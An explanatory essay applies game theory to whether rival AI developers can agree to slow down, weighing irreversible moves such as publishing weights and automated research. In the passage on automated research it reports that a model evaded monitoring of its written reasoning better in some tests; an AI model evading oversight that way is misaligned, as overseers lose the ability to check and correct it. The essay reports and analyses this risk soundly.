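# Cooperation among AI developers when one move may be irreversible

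## Who is racing, and which moves cannot be undone?

A small number of companies, with governments behind them, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer is a company or state project that trains such systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Each of these leaders also has a reason not to slow down first, since a rival developer may press ahead.

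Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes many ways for rivals to cooperate. Most of them rely on punishing whoever breaks the arrangement, after they have broken it. That punishment might come too late in a contest where one move could settle the outcome or end the contest for everybody. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how close the rivals are to one another in the race and which moves they could still take back.

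### The developers at the end of 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on most measures. Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them, as do Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a common set of tests on the major models and combines the results into one score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60 points. Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but it leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, the leaders tie at 62, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the blogger thezvi.

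User votes produce a different order from tests. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from a Chinese technology site, lists Google first at the end of November with 1527 points, Meta's best model at 1512, Anthropic's at 1507 and no OpenAI model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd with 1488. On the chess scale, the 39-point gap between Google's model and Kimi K3 means that voters would prefer Google's about 56 times in 100.

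Votes like these measure taste more than ability, and the gap between US and Chinese models is larger on general tests of ability. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese models are consistently months behind. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

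All these figures describe public models, but developers also keep newer ones in-house. OpenAI tracks how badly each of its models predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, read scores of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for an unreleased model off the company's chart. The true gaps between developers may therefore be wider or narrower than any ranking shows.

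### Two boats on a lake

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if all held back. Suppose two boats fish the same lake. Each skipper earns more by taking all the fish she can, whatever the other does, but if both do so, the stock shrinks and both earn less than if both had held back. When both take all they can, they are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither skipper gains by changing her own strategy alone, because holding back would only leave more fish for the other boat. An equilibrium is stable, but it may still be bad for everyone in it.

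However, the boats go out again every season. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and repetition changes the incentives because one skipper can retaliate next year against another's greed this year. The strength of that threat depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff is worth today. At a discount factor of 0.9, a hundred dollars next season is worth ninety now, and a hundred dollars the season after is worth eighty-one. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next season.

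The hazard rate measures that chance separately. It is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the fish stock faces a constant hazard of 5% a year, the probability that it survives ten years is e^(−0.05 × 10), about 61%. Fudenberg and Koh use the same idea in their model of two AI firms. Each firm weights a profit it expects *t* years from now by e^(−*rt*), where *r* measures impatience, multiplied by the probability that no disaster has struck by then. With *r* at 5% and no hazard, next year's profit has a weight of 0.951. A hazard of 5% lowers the weight to 0.905, so a firm that expects a disaster it cannot influence will behave exactly like a less patient firm.

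In AI, holding back means pacing, or advancing no faster than safety work allows, and fishing flat out means racing, or developing at full speed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies described their industry in nearly these terms, writing that the world may need the option to buy time but that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the statement is good evidence of how the pressure feels from inside. It is weaker evidence that everyone else would gain from a common slowdown, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. The statement also leaves open whether racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do or only when they race too, which makes a large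 difference to the remedy. The game does repeat, though, because the developers meet again with every new model.

### Moves a developer can take back

A move is irreversible if no later action can undo its main effect. Much of what developers do in a race is reversible. A developer that cuts a safety test short can run the full test next month. A developer that offers a model from its own servers can withdraw it, change it or limit who can use it. OpenAI, for example, limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS, and it can change that list at any time.

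Pausing is also reversible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses keeps its current capability and may resume at any time. But if its existing systems are already ahead of what safety research can handle, they continue to generate risk during the pause.

The usual ways of sustaining cooperation work for moves that can be undone, because rivals can respond in kind, the offender can go back to its old conduct, and everyone ends up roughly where they started.

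### Moves that stay made

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a move that cannot be undone. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. Once other people have downloaded the file, the developer can delete its own copy but cannot fix their copies or switch them off.

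The dispute is over how much harm follows. Published models trail the best private ones. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that on cybersecurity the strongest published models matched the top private models of six to seven months earlier. Defenders can use those months to prepare, but the lag evidently does not make a published model harmless. Epoch's researchers gave a published model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. It worked backwards from them to build attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, with no human input. Bogaart and colleagues add that the tests ran offline and that the same approach failed on Chrome. Firefox's makers can close the holes, so some of the damage is repairable even though the copies of the model are permanent.

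It is harder to say what is irreversible about automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. People can switch computers off, but they cannot unlearn a discovery and may lose the ability to correct systems they no longer understand. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. There is also no single date on which this step happens. Under its own safety rules, OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company also reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

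How much faster research would go is an open question. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend of recent years on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call that one data point. In contrast, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own offices and found that none met the standard for an employee. Those tasks are a research institute's daily work and not the training of new models, so the result is only indirect evidence about automated AI research.

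A disaster that ends everyone's prospects is irreversible by definition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The hazard is zero until the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. Beyond that, it is positive and never falls as that firm advances further. The model treats the size of the hazard as a parameter to vary. People dispute how large the real hazard is, and no one has measured it.

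### Is a decisive lead possible?

A decisive lead is an advantage so large that rivals can no longer punish or catch the leader. Such a lead is permanent by definition, so the remaining question is whether any developer could get one.

The argument in favour relies on automated research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research begins to run five times as fast, and the follower reaches the same point three months later. In those three months the leader does fifteen months' worth of work at the old pace and the follower does three, so the gap grows from three months of work to fifteen. The follower is still only three months behind in time, however, because it now works just as fast as the leader and can do the same work in three months. Such a gap is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the follower before it catches up, or if the speed-up depends on something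 the follower cannot get, such as computing power.

Experience so far supports the doubters. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. By 26 November, the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to Parekh. Rivals can also respond in ways other than catching up. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and by the AI Futures Project (2026) on how the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. A leader can still be punished if its data centres are within reach of such an attack, however good its models are.

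This record is strong evidence that nobody holds a decisive lead today. It is much weaker evidence about a time when AI systems do most of the research, because nobody has yet seen compounding close to the strength described in the argument.

Governments and companies may still act on the idea of a decisive lead. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. A state that reasons this way will keep racing whether or not a decisive lead exists.

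### Losing the power to punish and losing the future

In the lake example, either of two events would end cooperation. One skipper could buy the only harbour and lock the other boat out. The fish would still be there, but the excluded skipper could no longer respond to anything her rival did, so nobody could punish a breach (a departure from the agreed restraint). Alternatively, the fish stock could collapse. Both boats could still sail, but there would be no future catch to protect.

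The prospect of a decisive lead makes a developer more tempted to break an agreement, but the risk of a disaster that would ruin it too gives even a purely selfish developer some reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only the disaster. A firm in the model can get ahead and earn more, but it can never win outright and shut out its rival, so any restraint the model predicts may not carry over to a race that someone can win.

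Publishing a model's weights fits neither case neatly, because rivals can still retaliate against the publisher but cannot undo the release. Automated research could lead to either outcome.

Most moves are irreversible only with some probability. A shortened safety test usually does no lasting harm, but if each one carries a 2% chance of disaster, a developer that cuts ten short runs a risk of about 18%. Suppose another developer hands its research over to AI systems, with a 10% chance of a decisive lead, a 5% chance of disaster and an 85% chance that nothing permanent happens. Its rivals can then carry out their threat to retaliate in only 85% of cases. This makes the threat 15% weaker, but only the 10% chance of a decisive lead makes the breach more attractive.

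## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

A weaker threat of retaliation matters only if a developer would gain by racing while its rival holds back. Whether it would gain depends on what it expects from winning, losing and a disaster. The easiest way to work this out is to treat the race as a one-time game in which two developers simultaneously choose between racing and pacing, neither can respond to the other's choice, and the result is final.

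### One table, three games

Suppose each developer values a disaster at 0, a rival's safe win at 20, and its own safe win at 100. The chance of disaster is 20% if anyone races and 2% if both pace themselves. For simplicity, assume that a developer that races alone always wins, and that two developers that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning.

If both developers pace, each expects 58.8, which is the average of 100 and 20 multiplied by the 98% chance of no disaster. If only one races, it expects 80% of 100, or 80, and its rival expects 80% of 20, or 16. If both race, each expects 80% of 60, or 48. The table lists A's payoff first.

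| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 58.8, 58.8 | 16, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 16 | 48, 48 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (80 against 58.8) or races (48 against 16), and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 48 each, although they would get 58.8 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which each party does best by breaking cooperation, whatever the others do.

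If the risk from racing rises to 50%, racing alone is worth only 50, less than the 58.8 from pacing together, so a developer that expects its rival to pace will pace too. But if the rival races, racing brings 30 and pacing only 10, so the developer will also race. The game is now a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both developers pace and one in which both race.

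Making defeat milder has the same effect as raising the risk. With the risk back at 20% and a rival's win worth 80, pacing together is now worth 88.2 and racing alone is still worth 80.

The race becomes a third game, chicken, when two racers are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because closely matched developers skip more safety work. Each developer would like to race alone but would rather give way than have both race, as the last row of the next table shows. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

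| Value of rival's win | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 58.8 | 80 | 16 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 58.8 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Stag hunt |
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 88.2 | 80 | 64 | 72 | Stag hunt |
| 80 | 10% | 30% | 88.2 | 90 | 72 | 63 | Chicken |

If the risk is the same whether one developer races or both do, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk is high enough that racing alone is no better than both holding back. That threshold is about 41% if a rival's win is worth 20, and about 12% if it is worth 80.

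### Enforcement or assurance

Trust does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B will pace, A still prefers the 80 from racing to the 58.8 from pacing. The payoffs have to change, and enforcement changes them. A penalty of just over 21 points on racing would turn the first table into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 32 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

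Pacing in a stag hunt requires assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the rival will pace too. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an AI company should cooperate with another if, given the chance that the other cooperates, its expected payoff is higher from cooperating than from not cooperating. In the stag hunt with a 50% risk, a developer should pace if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will. If the risk rises to 70%, being 29% sure is enough.

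Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this condition. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the cells of the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from holding back together, lose less by holding back alone, gain less by exploiting the other's restraint, and lose more if both race. The paper uses "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete in everything else.

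Chicken is an exception, as noted in the footnotes on this class of games. In the chicken row above, a developer should pace only if it thinks the chance of its rival pacing is below 83%. If it thinks the chance is higher, it should race because its rival will probably pace, so reassuring it that the rival will pace would be a mistake.

The difference between enforcement and assurance is especially important when a move is irreversible. Most enforcement comes after a breach, and Askell and colleagues point out that a court can hold a company liable for an accident only if the accident is not catastrophic. Assurance has to come before the move, so it does not depend on anyone being able to punish afterwards. Askell and colleagues also note that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but the reverse is not true. A government unsure which game it faces would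 therefore be safer preparing for the prisoner's dilemma, if it has the means.

### The case for racing

People who want their own side to race usually think a rival's win would be very bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the next decade of AI was reportedly read in US policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to the investor Marc Andreessen, "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI* and quote both men as examples of people who hold it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.

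Aschenbrenner also thinks a treaty would not last. He warns that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that states would feel both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will. The incentive creates a prisoner's dilemma. The fear is a separate problem because it is enough to break down cooperation in a stag hunt, even when nobody wants to cheat.

Andreessen's ranking values a rival's win no higher than a disaster. If both are valued at 0, racing alone is the better choice in the first table until the risk of disaster passes 51%. The commentator Hunter Ash reached nearly the same figure in 2026. He argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI because building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is the same act as firing it. A state that holds back has nothing to fire in return if its rival builds one in secret. He concluded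 that holding back makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster "well north of 50%".

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development meets the defining condition of a prisoner's dilemma. He offers as evidence the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The example shows how fast rivals escalate when only the enemy suffers, so it is a poor test of how they would treat a technology that might also destroy its maker.

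### How bad is disaster compared with defeat?

A philosophy teacher replied to Ash and Aschenbrenner in August 2026 with the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The important difference between its table and the one above is that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and everybody's payoff stays at zero. If *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from disaster, racing alone has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure, if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

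The harm from losing does not appear in this formula, because nobody loses when nobody builds. The paper concludes that fear of a rival's victory can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct within the model, but the fear still raises how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is about 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 71% sure. Ash's worry therefore makes assurance harder to give, even for states that have no wish to win.

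The most damaging reply in the comments concerned *W*. One reader suggested that the value of winning might exceed the harm of disaster, since the winner could direct vast resources towards its own values. If winning were worth ten times as much, racing alone would be worthwhile up to a 91% risk of disaster. The reader doubted that leaders calculate like this, but suggested that a leader may also hurry in the hope that superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. The author granted that the heads of AI companies might well think this way, though he doubted that government leaders do. This matters because the formula uses the decision-maker's own values, and a person who expects to die within twenty years without the technology may accept a risk that their grandchildren would not.

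Another objection was that defeat might be mild, because a victorious rival would probably share many of the loser's values. The author replied that if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from defeat, both sides prefer racing together to pausing together when the risk of disaster is very low, so there is no social dilemma, at least between the racers. A third commenter proposed a game in which any launch kills everyone, so holding back can never hurt. In the author's model, that is true only if disaster is certain, although it could be true at lower risks if the loser's system might also cause a disaster.

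### From one game to the other in three steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, where the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They then change one payoff at a time.

First, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time for safety research and raises several risks, including nuclear instability. This makes the outcome worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader may never gain a decisive lead if rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint. Finally, they turn the game into a stag hunt by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation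 would reduce the risks further and might ease military tension.

They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that the order depends on judgements a supporter of racing could reject. The last step is the most questionable, because it counts the benefits of successful cooperation when the dispute is largely about whether cooperation can succeed. Their first step, though, is probably too cautious. They apply the extra danger only to a mutual race, but a developer that races alone also cuts safety work. Lowering the lone racer's payoff for that reason would have produced a stag hunt sooner.

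In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that the beliefs that make a state want to race, above all that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also make the race extremely dangerous. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

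Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a developer should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. In the stag hunt table, the best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race too.

### When one side is behind

In all these tables, the rivals are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states, one of which may be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts, and measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the gain from a safe win.

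When two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little doubt about whether the technology is possible, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the loss from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gain from winning, and that both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times the gain. Between these thresholds, they face a stag hunt.

Now suppose the loss from catastrophe is three times the gain, and one state has a lead that would let it win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does. The follower races because it has its best chance of overtaking when the leader pauses. It would pause only if the loss were more than about 3.6 times the gain. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Assuring the follower that the leader will pause does not help, because the follower already believes this and is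 taking advantage of it. If Chinese developers are months behind American ones, an American promise of restraint could lead them to race, unless it came with something that made their own restraint worthwhile.

### What the chief executives said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads one leading developer, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, who heads another, agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret these remarks as a sign that both firms want a slowdown if their competitors join it. Their model, in which play unfolds over time, separates the same two cases as the tables. At low risk a firm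 continues whatever its rival does, and at high risk it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

The remarks are weaker evidence for a stag hunt than they seem, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a common pause to a common race. The two games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already paused and it could race ahead unpunished, and neither man directly addressed that case. Amodei's wish for an enforceable agreement fits a prisoner's dilemma slightly better, although people often say "enforceable" when they mean "verifiable".

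A developer's praise for a pause is also weak evidence of its plans. In every table above, a developer is better off if its rival paces, whatever it does itself, so one that plans to race has as much reason to praise a pause as one that plans to keep it. And "better for the world" is a judgement about everyone's interests, while a payoff table for Anthropic would have to include its investors, its staff and its fear of falling behind. Both men supported slowing down again in September 2026, which shows consistency, but an action that required a sacrifice would reveal more about their payoffs than another statement. If the Davos remarks were sincere, neither man thinks a mutual race is better than a mutual pause.

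### Rivals who disagree about the game

The two developers may assess the payoffs differently. Suppose a rival's win is worth 20 to each, but A puts the risk from racing at 50% and B puts it at 20%. A is in a stag hunt and would pace itself if it trusted its rival to do the same, but B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If A knows what B believes, A will race as well, so one developer that thinks the risk is low can start a race the other did not want. Askell and colleagues describe the same effect among companies, where the less cautious see less downside to defecting and the cautious then expect to be exploited.

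A mistake about the other side's beliefs can do just as much damage. If both developers put the risk at 50% but each thinks the other puts it at 20%, both will race, although each would have paced had it known the other's real estimate. An honest exchange of risk estimates could solve the second case with little sacrifice from either developer. In the first case, it would only confirm A's fears, and somebody would still have to change B's mind about the danger or change what B stands to gain.

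## How does repetition sustain cooperation, and what does a final move do to it?

Developers face each other again with every new model, so each can base its next move on what its rivals did last time. This can stop two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma from racing, even without a court, a treaty or goodwill.

### The price of a breach

Four payoffs describe a single round between two developers. T, the temptation, is what a developer earns by racing while its rival paces. R, the reward, is what each earns if both pace, and P, the punishment, is what each earns if both race. S is what a developer earns by pacing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S.

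Suppose the rival follows grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until anyone breaches and then never cooperates again. A developer facing this rival can pace for ever and earn R in every round. With a discount factor of δ, pacing for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Alternatively, the developer can race at once. It earns T in this round. From the next round on, the rival races for ever, and the developer's best reply is to race too, so it earns P in every later round. Breaching is therefore worth

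T + δP/(1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives the grim-trigger condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Postponing the breach does not change whether it is worthwhile, because the developer faces the same comparison in every round. The condition is easier to meet when a breach gains little (T is close to R) or when mutual racing is very bad for the developers (P is low). With more than two developers, a lone racer can often take business from several rivals at once, which raises T and makes the condition harder to meet.

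For example, if T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, pacing forever is worth 3/0.2 = 15. A breach is worth 5 now plus 4 for all the later rounds of mutual racing, a total of 9. Compared with pacing, the breach gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round.

Grim trigger is harsher than necessary here. Over two rounds of mutual racing, the offender would lose 1.6 and 1.28 in today's terms, or 2.88 in total, which outweighs the gain of 2. The developers could then go back to pacing. A limited punishment like this is much safer when a developer might mistake an innocent act for a breach.

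### The folk theorem and its limits

Grim trigger is one case of a much more general result. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that if two players repeat a game without a fixed end and are patient enough, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum its rival could force on it. For three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out punishments.

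Those rewards matter because a threat works only if the punisher would carry it out. Grim trigger is credible in a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It isn't credible in chicken, because the punisher would rather give way than race back, and a rival that knows this has little reason to fear the threat.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it. In the illustration, a developer can always secure 1 a round by racing, so patient developers could settle on any feasible averages above 1 each. They could pace together and earn 3 each. Or, with S at 0, B could always pace while A races in one round out of three. A would then average about 3.7 and B only 2, but B would accept this if the alternative was a permanent race. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are. In 1993, Fudenberg and Maskin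 themselves called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions.

Repetition therefore replaces the original problem with a stag hunt if both developers choose between grim trigger and permanent racing. Each again needs assurance that the other will choose grim trigger.

The players must also be able to tell who did what. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the result to games in which players observe only the public consequences of each other's moves. Their main condition is that breaches by two different players must not produce the same pattern of consequences. If any of several developers could have caused an accident, the others do not know whom to punish.

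### A breach that wins the contest

All of this assumes that a breach makes the players hostile but otherwise leaves the game unchanged, which is false when the move is irreversible.

We can keep the illustrative numbers but suppose that a breach brings a decisive lead with probability *q*, in which case the winner earns 5 a round for ever, starting in the next round. With probability *d*, the breach causes a disaster, after which nobody earns anything. If neither happens, the rival retaliates as before.

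In today's terms, the later rounds are worth 0.8 × 5/0.2 = 20 to a developer with a decisive lead, 0 after a disaster and 4 in a mutual race. The breach is therefore worth

5 + 20*q* + 0*d* + 4(1 − *q* − *d*) = 9 + 16*q* − 4*d*.

Cooperation is still worth 15. With no risk of disaster, cooperation fails once *q* exceeds 37.5%. A developer that hands its research over to AI systems, with a 10% chance of a decisive lead and a 5% chance of disaster, can expect 10.4 from the breach, so the threat of retaliation would still deter it. The threshold is sensitive to the size of the prize. If a decisive lead were worth 10 a round instead of 5, cooperation would fail once *q* passed about 17%.

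The disaster term is small because a disaster takes away only what the offender would otherwise have had after the breach, which in most cases was the payoff of 4 from mutual racing. The offender had already given up the 15 from cooperation when it breached. Even if every breach that failed to win caused a disaster, cooperation would still fail once *q* passed 0.5.

This conclusion depends on valuing a disaster at 0, as a company might if it counted only its own lost profits. Someone who also counted the deaths might value it at −100. A 5% risk of disaster would then lower the value of the breach by 5.2, and *q* would have to exceed 70% for breaching to be the better choice. But most of the deterrence would then come from the fear of disaster, which would deter a developer even if no rival could retaliate.

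Patience usually helps cooperation because the punishment lies in the future. Here the prize lies there too. With *d* at 0, the grim-trigger condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − *q*)(T − P)].

In the illustration, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when *q* is 20%, and to 0.8 when *q* is 37.5%. At 50% it reaches 1, and beyond that no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. The folk theorem does not guarantee that the developers can cooperate, because it applies to a game that stays the same from round to round.

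### How sure must a developer be?

The 37.5% limit is generous because it applies only when the rival is certain to cooperate. A developer that doubts this must also consider what happens if it paces and the rival races.

Suppose that each developer chooses between grim trigger and permanent racing. Assume that S is 0, that a developer earns nothing after its rival shuts it out, and that neither gains a decisive lead when both race. If *q* is 20% and there is no risk of disaster, a developer that plays grim trigger earns 15 against a cooperator and 3.2 against a racer, while a developer that races earns 12.2 against a cooperator and 5 against a racer. A developer should then cooperate only if it is at least 39% sure that its rival will. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of *q*.

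| Chance of a decisive lead | Value of breaching against a cooperator | How sure a developer must be that its rival will cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 10.6 | 24% |
| 20% | 12.2 | 39% |
| 25% | 13.0 | 50% |
| 30% | 13.8 | 65% |
| 37.5% | 15.0 | 100% |

The required confidence rises quickly because the irreversible move increases both the gain from a breach and the loss to its victim.

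Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to cooperate or to race. In the illustration, cooperation stops being risk dominant when the chance of a decisive lead passes 25%, well before it stops being an equilibrium. Developers might be able to lower that chance by splitting one large move into several small ones.

### A last round that everybody can see

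Cooperation also depends on the prospect of future rounds, so a known final round undermines it. Suppose two developers know they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both race. In the ninth, both know they will race in the tenth whatever they do now, so neither can reward restraint or punish a breach, and both race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this unravelling. As Fudenberg and Maskin point out, the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds is mutual breach in every round.

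Cooperation depends less on the number of rounds than on whether another round is always likely. In the illustration, a game with an 80% chance of another round after each one can support cooperation, while a game of exactly five rounds cannot, even though both last five rounds on average. In the first game, a breach always puts future cooperation at risk because there is always a good chance of a next round.

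An uncertain end date does not always sustain cooperation. If both developers know that from some point onwards the chance of another round will be only one in ten, the future after that point is worth too little to support any restraint. Both will then defect at that point, as they would in a known last round, and this removes the reason to cooperate in each earlier round.

For AI developers, the last round is whichever generation of models settles the contest. If they all expected it to be the same generation, they would have little reason to hold back in earlier rounds. Uncertainty about when the last round will come helps, but only if the developer that might breach is uncertain. Suppose an unreleased system has just begun to do most of one developer's research. That developer may know that its next move is decisive while its rivals still expect several more rounds. Their expectation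 would do nothing to restrain it.

Uncertainty about a rival's character can help sustain cooperation even when everyone knows the end date. A selfish player may cooperate for most of a long game if its opponent might be one who always rewards cooperation, because defecting early would forfeit those rewards. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long enough game, even a tiny chance of an unusual opponent can restore the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. Which outcome it restores depends on the kind of unusual behavior the players suspect.

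### What happens in the laboratory

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) tested whether people respond to the possibility of future rounds or just to the length of the game. 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, a half or three quarters. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the dice games. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game.

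After a few games of practice, students cooperated in 9% of choices when there was no second round, 27% when a die roll gave them a one-half chance of another round, and 38% when the chance was three quarters. In the fourth round, 34.6% cooperated if the die might give them a fifth, but only 10.6% did in games they knew would end after four. Students also looked ahead to that ending, since first-round cooperation was 46.2% in the dice games and 34.6% in the four-round games, although both groups could expect to play four rounds.

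Dal Bó also used two payoff tables with different grim-trigger thresholds. In the first, T was 100 points, R was 65 and P was 35, which puts the threshold at 0.54. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, which lowers it to 0.45. When the chance of another round was 0.5, mutual cooperation was therefore an equilibrium only under the second table. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds under the second table and in 3.2% under the first. This is good evidence that the threshold is a lower limit, but exceeding it did not make mutual cooperation common.

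A single experiment's results could depend heavily on its design, so the survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) is more informative. It pooled raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. By their seventh game, 48.8% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 13.9% where it could not. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had worked on the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

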